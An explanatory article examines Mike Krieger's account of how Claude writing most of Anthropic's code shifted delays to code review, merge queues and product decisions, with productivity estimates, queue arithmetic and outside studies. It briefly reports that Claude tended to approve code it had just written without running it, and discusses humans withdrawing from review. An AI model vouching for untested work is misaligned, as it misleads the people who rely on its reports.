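# Mike Krieger on how AI coding moved the bottleneck to code review and product decisions

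## Who is Mike Krieger, and what did he say the bottleneck had become?

Mike Krieger is a software engineer and entrepreneur who co-founded the photo-sharing app Instagram and later ran product development at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In 2025, as Claude took over a growing share of the programming at Anthropic, Krieger began to say that this had moved the delays in making software there from writing code to the steps before and after it. Teams were now held up by deciding what to build and getting colleagues to agree, and then by checking the code and fitting it into the company's shared codebase. His account is early and firsthand, but Anthropic sells the coding tool as well as using it, so he had a commercial interest in the subject.

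Krieger grew up in Brazil, studied at Stanford and started Instagram with Kevin Systrom. They sold it to Facebook for $1 billion in 2012, and he left in 2018. The pair then spent about three years on Artifact, an app that used machine learning to recommend news, before closing it in 2024 and selling the technology to Yahoo. Krieger told that story at length in The Verge's *Anthropic's Mike Krieger wants to build AI products*.

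Krieger joined Anthropic as chief product officer in May 2024. Product and engineering had about 30 people at the time, Alex Heath reported two years later in *Anthropic's hunt to find the next Claude Code*, in his newsletter Sources. By autumn 2025 the product organisation had several hundred, and Krieger told Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, that he wanted to leave and found another company. He stayed, and around January 2026 moved to Anthropic Labs, the company's group for experimental products, where teams made up mostly of former founders work in two-week sprints. The media company Every describes him as co-lead of Labs, while Pelivanovic, in *Instagram's Co-Founder Says He Doesn't Review Every Line of Code Anymore*, gives his title as Member of Technical Staff. Krieger therefore made his 2025 remarks while running a fast-growing department, which will have trouble agreeing on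 things whether or not AI writes its code.

### From an idea to a release

Krieger has described a small case that shows the steps. Anthropic's chat app had a button for copying text or code out of an "Artifact", the panel where Claude puts documents and programs (unrelated to the news app of the same name). The company changed this to an export button and moved copying into a drop-down menu, and users wrote in to ask how to copy.

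Before the team can change it back, somebody has to decide that the complaint should take priority over other work, and the designers, engineers and product managers have to agree on a fix. Krieger calls this agreement "alignment", by which he doesn't mean aligning AI systems with human values here.

Next, an engineer writes the change in a separate copy of the code, or tells Claude Code to do it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes, runs and edits code on instruction and has been in research preview since February 2025. The change is submitted as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that somebody has to check before it joins the shared code. In this check, called code review, a colleague customarily reads the change line by line for mistakes and anything that will be hard to maintain later.

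An approved change then enters the merge queue, an automated line where changes wait for testing before they join the shared code. Companies use a queue because two changes can each work alone but break when combined. Finally, the company releases the new version to users and, unless the change is minor, has to explain it to them.

A bottleneck is the step whose capacity limits the output of the whole process. Suppose a company's engineers write ten pull requests a day, their colleagues can review twelve, and the queue can merge fifteen. Writing is the bottleneck. If a coding agent doubles the writing to twenty, reviewers still clear only twelve, so output rises by only a fifth and the review backlog grows by eight pull requests a day.

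### What he said, and when

Krieger's clear statements about this begin in 2025. He gave little hint of it in his first long interview in the job, an episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder that Metacast (2024), a podcast directory, lists under 9 September 2024. He did not mention review or merging as constraints. He said he hoped to use Claude to avoid doubling a product team of just over 100 people, and recalled that Instagram's 500 engineers were almost certainly no more productive than 250 had been. He also complained mildly that Anthropic had a document for every idea and that he sometimes had to ask whether anyone had acted on it. But he said the setup Claude needed for complex tasks was often not worth the trouble, because you could probably have done the job yourself. As long as that was true, writing code would remain the slow step.

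The first of them was a forecast. Business Insider's *Instagram cofounder says software engineer work is changing* (2025), published on 5 March, reported an interview with the venture capital podcast 20VC in which Krieger looked three years ahead, to about 2028. He thought engineers would mostly delegate work to AI and check the results. Part of their job would be "figuring out how to review things at scale" (quoted in Windows Central's *Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger claims software engineers will only review AI-generated code*), perhaps with AI tools or a revival of static analysis (software that inspects code without running it). Working out what to build would remain hard, and people would still do it. The forecast already contained both parts of his later argument, code review and product decisions.

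Three months later, Krieger spoke about this in the present tense on Lenny's Podcast, a show for product managers hosted by Lenny Rachitsky. They recorded the episode, *Mike Krieger*, in the week Anthropic launched its Claude 4 models, and it came out on 5 June 2025. Asked how product development had changed, Krieger said that engineering had changed a lot but the group of people around it had not, "for the worst in a lot of ways". He then described where work was getting stuck.

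Before coding began, the bottleneck was decision-making and team alignment. Krieger wanted to give people just enough strategy to go and explore on their own, and said he had not got that right yet. During building, teams had to keep out of each other's way and think through awkward cases early enough not to stall the engineers. Once the code was written, the merge queue could not handle the number of pull requests, and Anthropic had to "completely re-architect it". Krieger compared the launch to air traffic control, because many finished changes had to land in some order and add up to a product people could understand.

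In the interview, Rachitsky summed up the two bottlenecks as deciding and merging, and he, not Krieger, added that code review was probably part of it too. Krieger replied that reviewing had "really changed" and described how the Claude Code team had largely given up reading every line. He was reporting a new practice more than complaining of a delay. Anthropic itself said plainly in 2026 that human review had become a bottleneck there.

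To explain the pattern, Krieger cited *The Goal*, a 1984 business novel by Eliyahu Goldratt about a manager trying to save a failing factory. The manager learns that a few slow machines limit the output of the whole plant. Speeding up the other machines only adds to the pile of half-finished parts waiting for the slow ones, and once he fixes those, another part of the plant becomes the limit. Krieger called this "critical path theory", though Goldratt's own name for it is the theory of constraints. The theory fits Krieger's account fairly well, since he kept finding new bottlenecks.

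### How much of the code was Claude writing?

Krieger's argument assumes that Claude had increased the volume of code enough to overwhelm steps designed for human output. The figure usually quoted with the interview, that AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, came from Rachitsky. He mentioned a range of 70% to 90% that people at Anthropic had shared, and used the top of that range in his question. Krieger did not dispute it, and the episode's page, *Anthropic's CPO on what comes next* on Lenny's Newsletter, lists 90% among the takeaways. Krieger himself said that Claude Code had generated over half of the company's pull requests, probably over 70% by then, and that he "would be shocked" if it had written less than 95% of its own code. He called the 95% figure a guess and said he would have to ask the team.

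Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In October he called this "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then moments later narrowed the claim to many teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an outside assessment from the same month by an AI safety group, put the company-wide share of merged lines nearer 50%. It drew on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic staff, so it is only an informed estimate. If it is about right, the 90% figure that Rachitsky put to Krieger in June was much too high for the company as a whole.

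Anthropic published a measured figure on 4 June 2026 (date from Fortune, 2026). In the company's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared. The latest figure is 90%, from the headline of Ducellier (2026), *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, a 27 October 2026 article on Anthropic's filing for its share sale.

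| When | Share | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | over 50%, "probably" over 70% | pull requests at Anthropic | Krieger on Lenny's Podcast |
| June 2025 | 95% or more (a guess) | Claude Code's own code | Krieger on Lenny's Podcast |
| October 2025 | about 50% | merged lines, whole company | Redwood Research |
| February 2026 | "effectively 100%" | code for most Anthropic products | Krieger |
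| May 2026 | over 80% | merged lines, whole company | Anthropic |
| October 2026 | 90% | Claude's code | Ducellier |

Krieger's "effectively 100%" in February 2026 and the company's 80% three months later probably differ mostly because they measure different things. He was speaking of most products, while the 80% covers all code merged to production. The 80% is also a conservative count. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its system for crediting lines to Claude misses some, and that the remainder includes files generated by other software rather than typed by a human. According to the same footnote, the 90% or more that Anthropic's leaders had been quoting includes scripts and experimental code that never merge. Redwood Research had made the same distinction eight months earlier, saying that the share in autumn 2025 was also closer to 90% if every throwaway script was counted.

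### How much more code was there?

Claude could write all of a company's code without the company producing more code than before, in which case the merge queue wouldn't grow. Anthropic has given three figures for growth per engineer, in different units. One is a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer per day. Another, from March 2026, is a 200% rise in code output per engineer over a year, or a tripling. Finally, *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

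The two figures are partly compatible. Pull requests can grow in size as well as number, and Krieger said in 2025 that Claude's were probably too large for most people to review, so lines of code should rise faster than pull requests. The figures also relate to different bottlenecks, since a merge queue handles pull requests and a human reviewer reads lines. The threefold figure is measured from early 2025, and the eightfold figure from the flat years before Claude Code.

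Most of the growth in merged code came after Krieger described the problem. Lines merged per engineer held steady from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI models can do, reads Anthropic's chart as showing 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 and then 8 times. The figure was therefore probably below 2.5 times when Krieger said in mid-2025 that the merge queue had already broken. Hiring would have added to the total, but a fairly modest increase still seems to have been enough to break the queue.

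### Why eight times the code is less than eight times the output

Favaro and Clark themselves warn that the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts quantity and ignores quality. In a note of July 2026, Kwa tried to work out how much of an overstatement. The simplest version of his model treats a researcher's output $Y$ as a product of two inputs, code ($q_n$) and everything else ($q_o$), such as thinking, running experiments and talking to people:

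$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. If the amount of code grows by a factor of $M$ and everything else stays fixed, output grows by a factor of $M^{\beta}$. So if coding took half the time, eight times as much code would multiply output by only $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, even if the new code were as good as the old.

Kwa next varied how well code can stand in for other work. The result stays within 3% of 2.8 across a wide middle range. In the extreme case, where code is worthless without a matching amount of other work, total code could at most have doubled, however fast Claude produced it. It rose eightfold, so in Kwa's model the rest of the job cannot have been a hard cap on the amount of code. Since the eightfold figure counts merged code, whatever was holding up the merge queue in spring 2025 had clearly eased by 2026.

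But the new lines may well be worth less than the old ones. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines for the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. A middle value of 1.83 cuts Anthropic's eightfold rise to a factor of about 4.4, and the gain in output to a factor of roughly 2. Some of the new code is also code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a web tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks. People may also spend more time coding because it has become fun.

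He settled on a central estimate of about 2.5 times, from coding agents alone. He didn't go lower mainly because AI was already writing most of the code at the end of 2025, when volume was 2.5 times the old level, so a switch to wordier code cannot explain much of the later rise to 8 times.

Kwa states at the top that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no human besides Kwa did. One colleague, Nate Rush, accepts that a doubling is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times than 8. Kwa's formula then gives a gain of about 1.6. Rush also isn't sure whom the average covers. Anthropic counts anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, and Kwa notes that the eightfold figure is a mean, so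 it doesn't establish the increase for the median engineer. Settling most of these questions would require Anthropic's internal data.

The dispute matters less to Krieger's argument than it might seem, because lines of code are a fairly good measure of how much there is to check, even though they are a poor measure of productivity. Wordy or barely useful code adds little to what a company achieves, but once somebody submits it, it still takes up a place in the merge queue and a reviewer's time.

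## Why did reviewing and merging become slow, and what did Anthropic change?

Writing code is only part of getting a change to users, so speeding it up helps only so much. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first applied to programs running on several processors, puts a number on this. If coding takes up a fraction $f$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by

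$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose coding takes 40% of the time on a job and Claude makes it ten times faster. Coding then takes 4% of the old time and the other work still takes 60%, so the job takes 64% of the old time, a speed-up of about 1.6. Instant coding would only raise that to 1.67. Dubach, a blogger who applies the law to software, puts coding at 25% to 35% of the development cycle, which lowers the maximum speed-up to between about 1.3 and 1.5.

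The formula overstates the gain here, because it assumes that the other steps take no longer than before. If ten engineers each open one pull request a day, and each request takes 45 minutes to review, the team spends 7.5 hours a day on reviewing. If Claude triples the number of pull requests, reviewing takes 22.5 hours a day, or two and a quarter hours per engineer, and more if the pull requests are also larger.

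Most of the delay is usually waiting rather than reading. *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (apenwarr, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that each layer of approval multiplies the elapsed time by ten. A bug fix that takes 30 minutes to write takes about five hours to get reviewed by a colleague at the next desk. If Claude writes the fix in three minutes, the total falls from five and a half hours to just over five. apenwarr bases the rule on experience and admits there is no theory behind it.

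The backlog of pull requests can get very long. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay from February 2026, gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source project with more than 2,500 open pull requests. Some changes wait so long that the surrounding code changes and they can no longer be merged. One remedy is to accept fewer pull requests. The maintainers of another project, Pi, automatically close those from anyone they don't already trust. Anthropic instead tried to get more pull requests reviewed and merged.

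### The merge queue

A merge queue that tests one change at a time, at 20 minutes per test, can handle at most 72 changes a day. If engineers submit 100 a day, the queue grows by 28 a day, and after five days a new change has 140 ahead of it and waits nearly two days. The queue can also back up without exceeding that limit, because engineers don't submit work evenly around the clock. If 72 changes arrive over a ten-hour working day, 42 are still waiting at the end of it, and the last one merges 14 hours later.

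The usual fix is to test several changes together. GitHub (2024) described how the queue for its own code groups pull requests, removes any that conflict and regroups the rest. It can release 30 or more at once. GitHub's previous system could release at most about 15, and engineers sometimes waited over eight hours before a conflict removed their change. With groups of four, the imaginary queue above could handle 288 changes a day if every group passed. When a group fails, the queue has to split it and test again to find the change that caused the failure.

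Grouping also slows merging. *Merge fast or merge cheap* (Draward, 2025) reports simulations by Trunk, a company that sells merge queues and used Krieger's remarks to promote them. Going from single changes to groups of 16 cut the testing time per pull request from about 41 minutes to 9, but the average wait to merge rose from 42 minutes to 65, partly because changes had to wait for a group to fill. A company can also test unrelated changes in parallel if it pays for more machines.

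Krieger did not say which of these methods, if any, Anthropic used when it re-architected its queue in 2025, and no public account of that redesign seems to exist. Anthropic (2026) has described a later, larger project, reporting in October that merges had risen from around 2,500 a day in May to over 30,000 in September. The new bottlenecks were source control (the system that stores the code and its history) and the systems that build and test the code.

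Anthropic had been using Git, the standard source control tool. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company's test machines alone fetched a copy of the code about 25 million times a day, and each compressed copy was over 25 gigabytes. A team of seven built a replacement called Scion, and the migration took five months. InfoQ's *How Anthropic Redesigned Source Control for AI-Driven Development* (2026) explains that Scion does more of the work on central servers and keeps shared stores of frequently used data, but engineers lose some of Git's ability to work offline.

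The 30,000 figure may be closer to a record than to a typical day. Willison says Anthropic's chart shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on September 9. At either rate, the volume was several times what it had been in May. The systems for handling code had become a bottleneck again, a little over a year after Krieger said Anthropic had rebuilt its merge queue.

### From reading every line to asking Claude

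Adding machines helps less with code review, because a person can only read so fast. Krieger told Lenny's Podcast in June 2025 that the Claude Code team had given up line-by-line review, partly because they had found that Claude was generally right. A second Claude now read the code, and a person did something closer to acceptance testing, trying out a change to see whether it did what it should. Krieger said this had gone well so far, but he could imagine it "going off the rails" and leaving Anthropic with a codebase that nobody could maintain and even Claude couldn't understand.

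Krieger sounded more confident by February 2026. At a Cisco event, he said Anthropic had trained and prompted Claude to be an "adversarial code reviewer" and called it a "super tough grader", according to ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself*. When he opened a pull request, Claude would list any security vulnerabilities in it and suggest other ways to structure the code.

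A tough grader can find faults in the code, but it doesn't show that the engineer who submitted the code understands it. In a March 2026 interview with Every, Krieger said he would ask engineers why they had done something one way rather than another, and often the choice had come from the model. That choice was probably reasonable, but it might not be the best fit for the rest of the system. He wanted "proof of thoughtfulness" as well as proof that the change worked. One engineer told him they had gone back over Claude's work because they knew he would ask about it.

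Krieger pressed people like this on only a minority of pull requests, such as those that reworked a system and added components other code would depend on, where unexamined choices could pile up into a "tower of assumptions". He had also stopped taking Claude's word that its code worked. Unless told otherwise, Claude tended to read the code it had just written and approve it, so he told it to run the change and prove that it worked before opening a pull request.

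### Anthropic's Code Review tool

On 9 March 2026 Anthropic released a version of its internal reviewer to business customers. When someone opens a pull request, several agents look for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. The author gets one summary comment plus notes on particular lines. Cat Wu, who leads product for Claude Code, told O'Reilly that five to ten agents run at once with slightly different tasks. The team had plotted the number of agents against the share of bugs they caught and picked a thorough, expensive setting. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, so reviewing the imaginary team's 30 daily pull requests would cost $450 to $750.

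Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that, inside the company, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% before the tool to 54% with it. The tool's agents found something in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. In one case the agents flagged a one-line change that would have broken authentication for a live service, and the engineer said they would have missed the problem.

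These figures show that the agents comment a lot and that engineers seldom object. They don't show how many bugs the agents missed, because engineers can't mark a finding incorrect if the agents never reported it. Engineers may also ignore a doubtful comment without marking it. Anthropic gives no before-and-after figures for defects that reached users or hours people spent reviewing, which are what a company would most want to know. The rise from 16% to 54% does suggest that most pull requests at Anthropic had been getting little more than a quick look under the old system.

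In March the tool could not approve pull requests, because Anthropic considered approval "still a human call". The Claude Code team loosened the rule within months. In June, Fung wrote in *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) that people now reviewed where their expertise mattered, for example on legal questions and security-sensitive code. A month later, Wu said in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) that designated owners still checked every critical change to the core of the product by hand, while Claude alone reviewed many changes to its outer layers. The team had made this shift over more than six months, removing the human reviewer from a set of files only once Claude seemed to be catching every problem in them.

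### The limit on understanding

At the same conference in July 2026, Krieger said Anthropic was "definitely still bottlenecked on reviews", especially for changes to a system's architecture. But he thought the shortage of reviewing time was a smaller problem than people's difficulty understanding what a change was doing, because a company can set aside more time.

In AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Builds* (2026), Krieger gave the example of a 2,000-line pull request. The colleague who received it could only reply that it looked like code. So Krieger's team began sending code with a document in which Claude explains the change's purpose and trade-offs. The reviewer can then argue about the purpose, and the team can measure how the change behaves in use.

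Krieger admitted that he doesn't read every line of code himself. On important pull requests, he gives Claude the questions he would have asked and has it investigate. For cosmetic changes, he is content to "fix forward", which means merging them and repairing any mistakes with another change. This seems to conflict with Wu's statement to O'Reilly that Anthropic still expected engineers, for now, to understand every line an agent wrote. Both statements could be true if Wu meant authors and Krieger meant reviewers, but Krieger's complaint in March was about authors who hadn't made the choices in their code.

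Claude also writes the explanations, so if it has misunderstood the task, its account of the change may be clear but wrong. That makes the measurements after release more important.

By October the Claude Code team had turned Krieger's rough division between important and cosmetic changes into a formal system. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, Wang (2026) describes a classifier that estimates a change's risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Some parts of the code always need human review. A change can't merge while findings from Claude's bug review or a separate security review are unresolved, and the merge queue tests it again on the latest code. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one human, who can be the author.

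Wang reports that merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. That share is better evidence than a count of comments because it reflects what happened after merging. But if the volume exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team still undid about 20% more changes in total. The share also leaves out mistakes that nobody has noticed and those the team fixed with a new change instead of undoing the old one.

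It also does not settle Krieger's worry from 2025 that people would lose their overview of the code. The same post says that nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, a remark that InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) put in its headline. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. People had evidently lost that overview, but Claude could apparently still work on the code.

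### Do other companies have the same problem?

The largest figures come from Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026*, which covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Faros, which sells software for tracking engineers' work, compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. The median time in review was 441.5% higher in the high-use quarters, and pull requests merged without review by either a person or an agent rose by 31.3%.

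A working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, updated in November 2026, covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). Firms adopted AI tools at different times, and Chen and Stratton used those differences to help separate the effect of the tools from other changes.

| Change with AI adoption | Faros | Chen and Stratton, via Woodruff |
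|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | +16.2% merged per developer | +35.7% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +156.6% (median) | +59.9% |
| Time in review | +441.5% (median), +199.6% (average) | +58.5% |
| Comments per pull request | +25% | +38.6% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% | no significant change |

The Harvard and Faros studies both found that review slows down a lot when AI use rises, so Krieger's bottleneck isn't unique to Anthropic. The Harvard estimates of the slowdown are probably more reliable. A team's high-use quarters will mostly be its recent ones, so the Faros comparison also reflects everything else that changed over that time, and Faros reported only the measures that showed a statistically significant link with AI use. The 31.3% is also a relative increase, so a rise from 10% of pull requests to about 13% would produce it.

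The evidence on whether quality suffered is mixed. Faros also found that incidents per pull request more than tripled. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms moved people from coding to checking, raising review labour by 43.4%, and that bug reports stayed level. Woodruff, who had argued days earlier that most teams were rubber-stamping AI code, took this as evidence that he was wrong. He notes that the paper has no data on incidents, so it doesn't directly contradict Faros's finding.

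In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) looked at 33,707 pull requests that coding agents had submitted to public projects. Of these, 28.3% merged within about a minute. Almost all of those fast merges came from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, which had 42.9% of its pull requests merged that quickly. The rate for Claude 3.5 was 2.9%, though on only 523 pull requests. Nobody can review much code in a minute, so many of the fast merges were probably changes that someone had asked for and accepted with little or no review.

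The study's more useful result is that a simple model could predict which pull requests would take the most review effort, mainly from their size and the types of file they touched. The fifth that the model ranked highest contained 69% of the pull requests that went on to attract the most reviews and comments. A later study of the same collection, *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026), found that the number of comments and the time to merge were only modestly predictable at submission, and that much seemed to depend on the reviewers' availability and the team's habits. A risk classifier like the Claude Code team's mostly needs to identify the pull requests that will take the most effort, which is easier than predicting how long each one will take.

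### Can Claude check Claude?

Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and on the Claude Code team it now does most of the reading too. If Claude misunderstands something while writing, another copy with the same training may well misunderstand it while reviewing. Osmani (2026) warned of this in *Agentic Code Review*, written four months before the Anthropic post he worked on. He said that models writing and reviewing code in a loop tend to miss the same problems, especially when they come from the same family, and may confidently agree on the same mistake.

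Osmani cites an engineer who ran four competing review tools on 146 pull requests. The tools flagged 617 places in the code, of which 93.4% were flagged by only one tool and none by all four. Osmani concludes that teams should use two reviewers of different makes. The result also implies that each tool missed most of what the others found, unless many of the flags were false alarms. The comparison didn't measure how much the findings of several copies of Claude overlap, and giving them different tasks, as Anthropic does, might reduce that overlap somewhat.

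The usual reply is that human reviewers weren't doing very well either. Anthropic said in March that reviewers were skimming many pull requests rather than reading them closely, and its own 16% figure supports this. A reviewer that reads everything but has some blind spots is probably better than a busy colleague who skims.

That seems to me a convincing case for having Claude read every pull request, and a weaker one for leaving people out.

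A person who only skims a change may still notice that it solves the wrong problem, or that nobody thought to specify some behaviour. Osmani expects models to keep missing those omissions. Wu told Willison that after an incident, the Claude Code team adds the pull request that caused it to the tests that every new version of the reviewer has to pass. This helps the team find the reviewer's blind spots, but only after a bug has caused an incident.

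## Why did he think deciding what to build was the harder constraint?

Krieger expected choosing the right problem to stay slow for longer than writing code. A company can buy more machines for its merge queue and have Claude read its pull requests, but neither helps much when colleagues disagree about what a product is for or don't yet know what its users want. A reviewer may notice that a change solves the wrong problem, but only after someone has built it.

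In 20VC's *Mike Krieger, Instagram Co-Founder & Anthropic CPO* (March 2025), Krieger argued that getting a team to agree, solving real problems for users and settling on a coherent strategy would still be "the constraint", however much code the models wrote. He thought people did this best by working it out in a room together, and that models were probably more than a year from solving it.

When code takes less work to write, strategy can even get harder, because a company can try more ideas. Krieger said on Lenny's Podcast in June that a company could probably take on more than before but still couldn't do everything, and that if it seemed to be trying to, people would be confused about what it stood for. A year later, Anthropic reported that its employees, working with Claude, had come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company could pursue. It gave no numbers, but this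 is what one would expect if Krieger was right.

### Minimum viable strategy

In June 2025, Krieger wanted to give teams light guidance that he called "minimum viable strategy". The phrase plays on "minimum viable product", the smallest version of a product that is worth putting in front of users. He meant it to let people start building without waiting for more decisions from above.

It is hard to judge how much strategy teams need, and Krieger was still looking for the right amount. Teams with too little build things that overlap or don't add up to a product, but too much leaves them waiting for a strategy document, and the models may have improved by the time it is finished.

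When building gets faster, deciding what to build takes up a larger share of the total time. Wu told Willison in July 2026 that a product manager might once have spent six months getting several teams to agree on a specification before anyone wrote code. She said that going from an idea to building it used to take six to twelve months and now takes perhaps a week. If a company still took six months to reach agreement but only a week to build, it would spend about 96% of its time on agreement. Wu advised engineers to develop more business and product sense, because they now needed better taste in what was worth building.

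### What Krieger hoped Claude would do

Krieger expected AI to help people with this work. He had started 2025 by writing a document about where Claude was missing from Anthropic's product process, and by June he thought deciding what to build was "the next one to go". That sounds more optimistic than his March forecast, but he was mostly describing AI that would help people decide rather than replace them.

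One way Krieger used Claude was to criticize his strategy drafts. He had been giving it drafts for a year, but for most of that time its comments were bland and raised points he had already considered. He said this changed only with Claude Opus 4. When he used that model with Claude's research feature to examine his strategy for the second half of the year, it suggested an angle that was new to him, and he adopted it at once. He also learned to ask Claude to "roast" a strategy instead of asking what could be better. Claude tends to be polite, so asking it to be brutal produced something closer to ordinary criticism.

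This is one executive's impression of a model his company had just started selling, and a new comment may still be wrong. Even a very good critic only improves a document that the author's colleagues still have to agree with.

Krieger's second hope was that Claude would turn user feedback into proposed code changes. It would read Anthropic's Discord server, its user forum and posts on X, report the problems coming up, suggest a solution and open a pull request. He thought models could already find and report the problems and probably suggest solutions, and that combining all the steps was achievable within the year.

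His example was the copy button that Anthropic had turned into an export button. When the complaints arrived, he would have liked Claude to return an hour later with a pull request reversing the change, in case the team wanted it. Claude would eventually also set up an A/B test, which gives groups of users different versions and compares what they do, and the team would check the results a week later.

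Krieger thought the main obstacle was missing context rather than weak reasoning. Claude could propose a fix, but only if it had access to the complaints, the code and the usage figures, which were in separate systems. He was therefore excited about the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to other software. He acknowledged that Claude's taste in interfaces was imperfect and that a designer might want to solve the problem differently.

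Much of this chain was working by mid-2026. Anthropic had released Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in a team's Slack channels. Wu said people could tell it to watch a channel for bug reports, open a pull request to fix each one and notify the engineer who had last worked on that code. The internal version was landing 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. Krieger told AI Engineer's conference that one colleague had put Claude in charge of part of the codebase and told it to monitor a feedback channel and take on tasks from it. Krieger realised he had been underusing the tool.

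The prediction was roughly right, though a little early. It is harder to tell whether context had been the limit, because the models also improved a great deal that year. In Krieger's example, Claude prepares the reversal "if we do want to change it back". An A/B test could show that more people copy text when the old button returns, but the team would still have to decide whether it cares more about copying or exporting.

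### Burbn in two hours

By March 2026 Krieger had moved to Labs and built a lot with Claude himself. He told Every about a thought experiment in which he considered which parts of creating Instagram would now be trivial. He and Systrom had spent almost a year on an app called Burbn, which wasn't working, before they built and launched Instagram in about three months. When Krieger had Claude rebuild Burbn, it took about two hours.

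The comparison makes Claude look better than it should, because someone had already decided what Burbn was. Claude also added photo filters, which Burbn never had and which helped make Instagram famous. Krieger suspected that Claude was drawing on what Burbn later became. This still supports his point about decisions. He thought faster tools could have helped him and Systrom reach some of their dead ends sooner, but it had taken a lot of real use to show them which features to drop.

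Krieger also thought that building slowly had given him an intuition for what belongs in a product. In one week on Instagram, Systrom made all the filters while Krieger wrote the rest of the app, often until four in the morning, and had to decide questions such as how location should work. Claude now makes many such decisions while building an app. A person can ask it to check in, but may not develop the same intuition. Krieger feared that this would lead to generic products, and suggested it was part of the reason so few new consumer apps had become popular. He was speculating, and there are other possible reasons, such as the difficulty of getting anyone to try another app.

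He was more definite that models tend to add things. He said they were good at adding features but not necessarily at working out what to cut. Similarly, when he showed Claude a prompt and a mistake it had caused, Claude would usually add another instruction, until the prompt was too long to follow well.

People do this too, especially when code takes little effort to write. One Labs team "way overbuilt" the first version of a product before even its early users had seen it. Each extra option took only one pull request, so the team kept adding them. Together, the options made the product hard to test and hard to explain to newcomers. Ten features that users can switch on or off independently produce 1,024 possible combinations, and a team that can build all ten in a day still has to make sure the combinations work. Dan Shipper, who was interviewing Krieger, compared such a product to a tree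 grown indoors, which is weak because it has never stood up to wind.

Anthropic took the opposite approach with Cowork, its agent for general office work. Krieger said the company built the first version in 10 days and left out a hundred things it could have included. He doubted that another two months and 50 more features would have made it more useful, since users would probably have wanted something else. But Anthropic had been "noodling on" a product of that kind for a long time before it decided to release one, so most of the delay seems to have come before those 10 days.

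Cutting features after release is harder still, and faster coding doesn't make it easier. Claude's chat app had a feature called Styles, which let people set how Claude wrote. Few people used it, but when Anthropic considered removing it, the company found that a few business customers depended on it, including one whose chief executive had personally written a house style for every employee. Krieger said in July that Anthropic had recently removed it anyway. He recalled that Instagram had features that only 4% or 5% of people used, but twenty such features can together include one that nearly everyone uses.

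In July 2026 Krieger also said that writing code "was never the limiting part" for a startup. Taken literally, this contradicts his claim that the bottleneck had moved. But he added that code may have limited the timeline, and that whether a startup succeeds depends on how well it understands its users and its field. He was explaining why companies fail, whereas in 2025 he had mostly been explaining why work was slow. Deciding what to build affects both, which is probably why he kept returning to it.

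### Can a team try things instead of deciding?

If an idea takes little work to build, a team can sometimes build it and see whether anyone uses it instead of arguing about it first. The Claude Code team does this routinely. Wu told Willison that new features go first to Anthropic's own staff and some early customers. A feature has to reach a set number of active users, and keep enough of them, before the team releases it to everyone. Engineers know the target in advance, and an unpolished feature tends to fail because people stop using it.

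Wu gave an example in which this worked better than her own judgement. A feature called remote control lets people use a phone to direct a Claude Code session running on their computer. She didn't see the need for it, because she started her own tasks in the cloud and thought others should do the same. After the release, many people told her that they left their laptops plugged in at night and ran Claude Code from the couch. If the team had relied on her opinion, it might never have built the feature.

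Starting again has also become a way to try out ideas. Programmers have traditionally avoided rewriting working software because the new version can take a year and lose things the old one got right. Krieger said Labs had several times built a whole product, found it too complicated or based on a wrong assumption, and replaced it within days. Claude could check the new version for anything missing. A wrong decision about what to build therefore takes much less time to correct than it did at Burbn.

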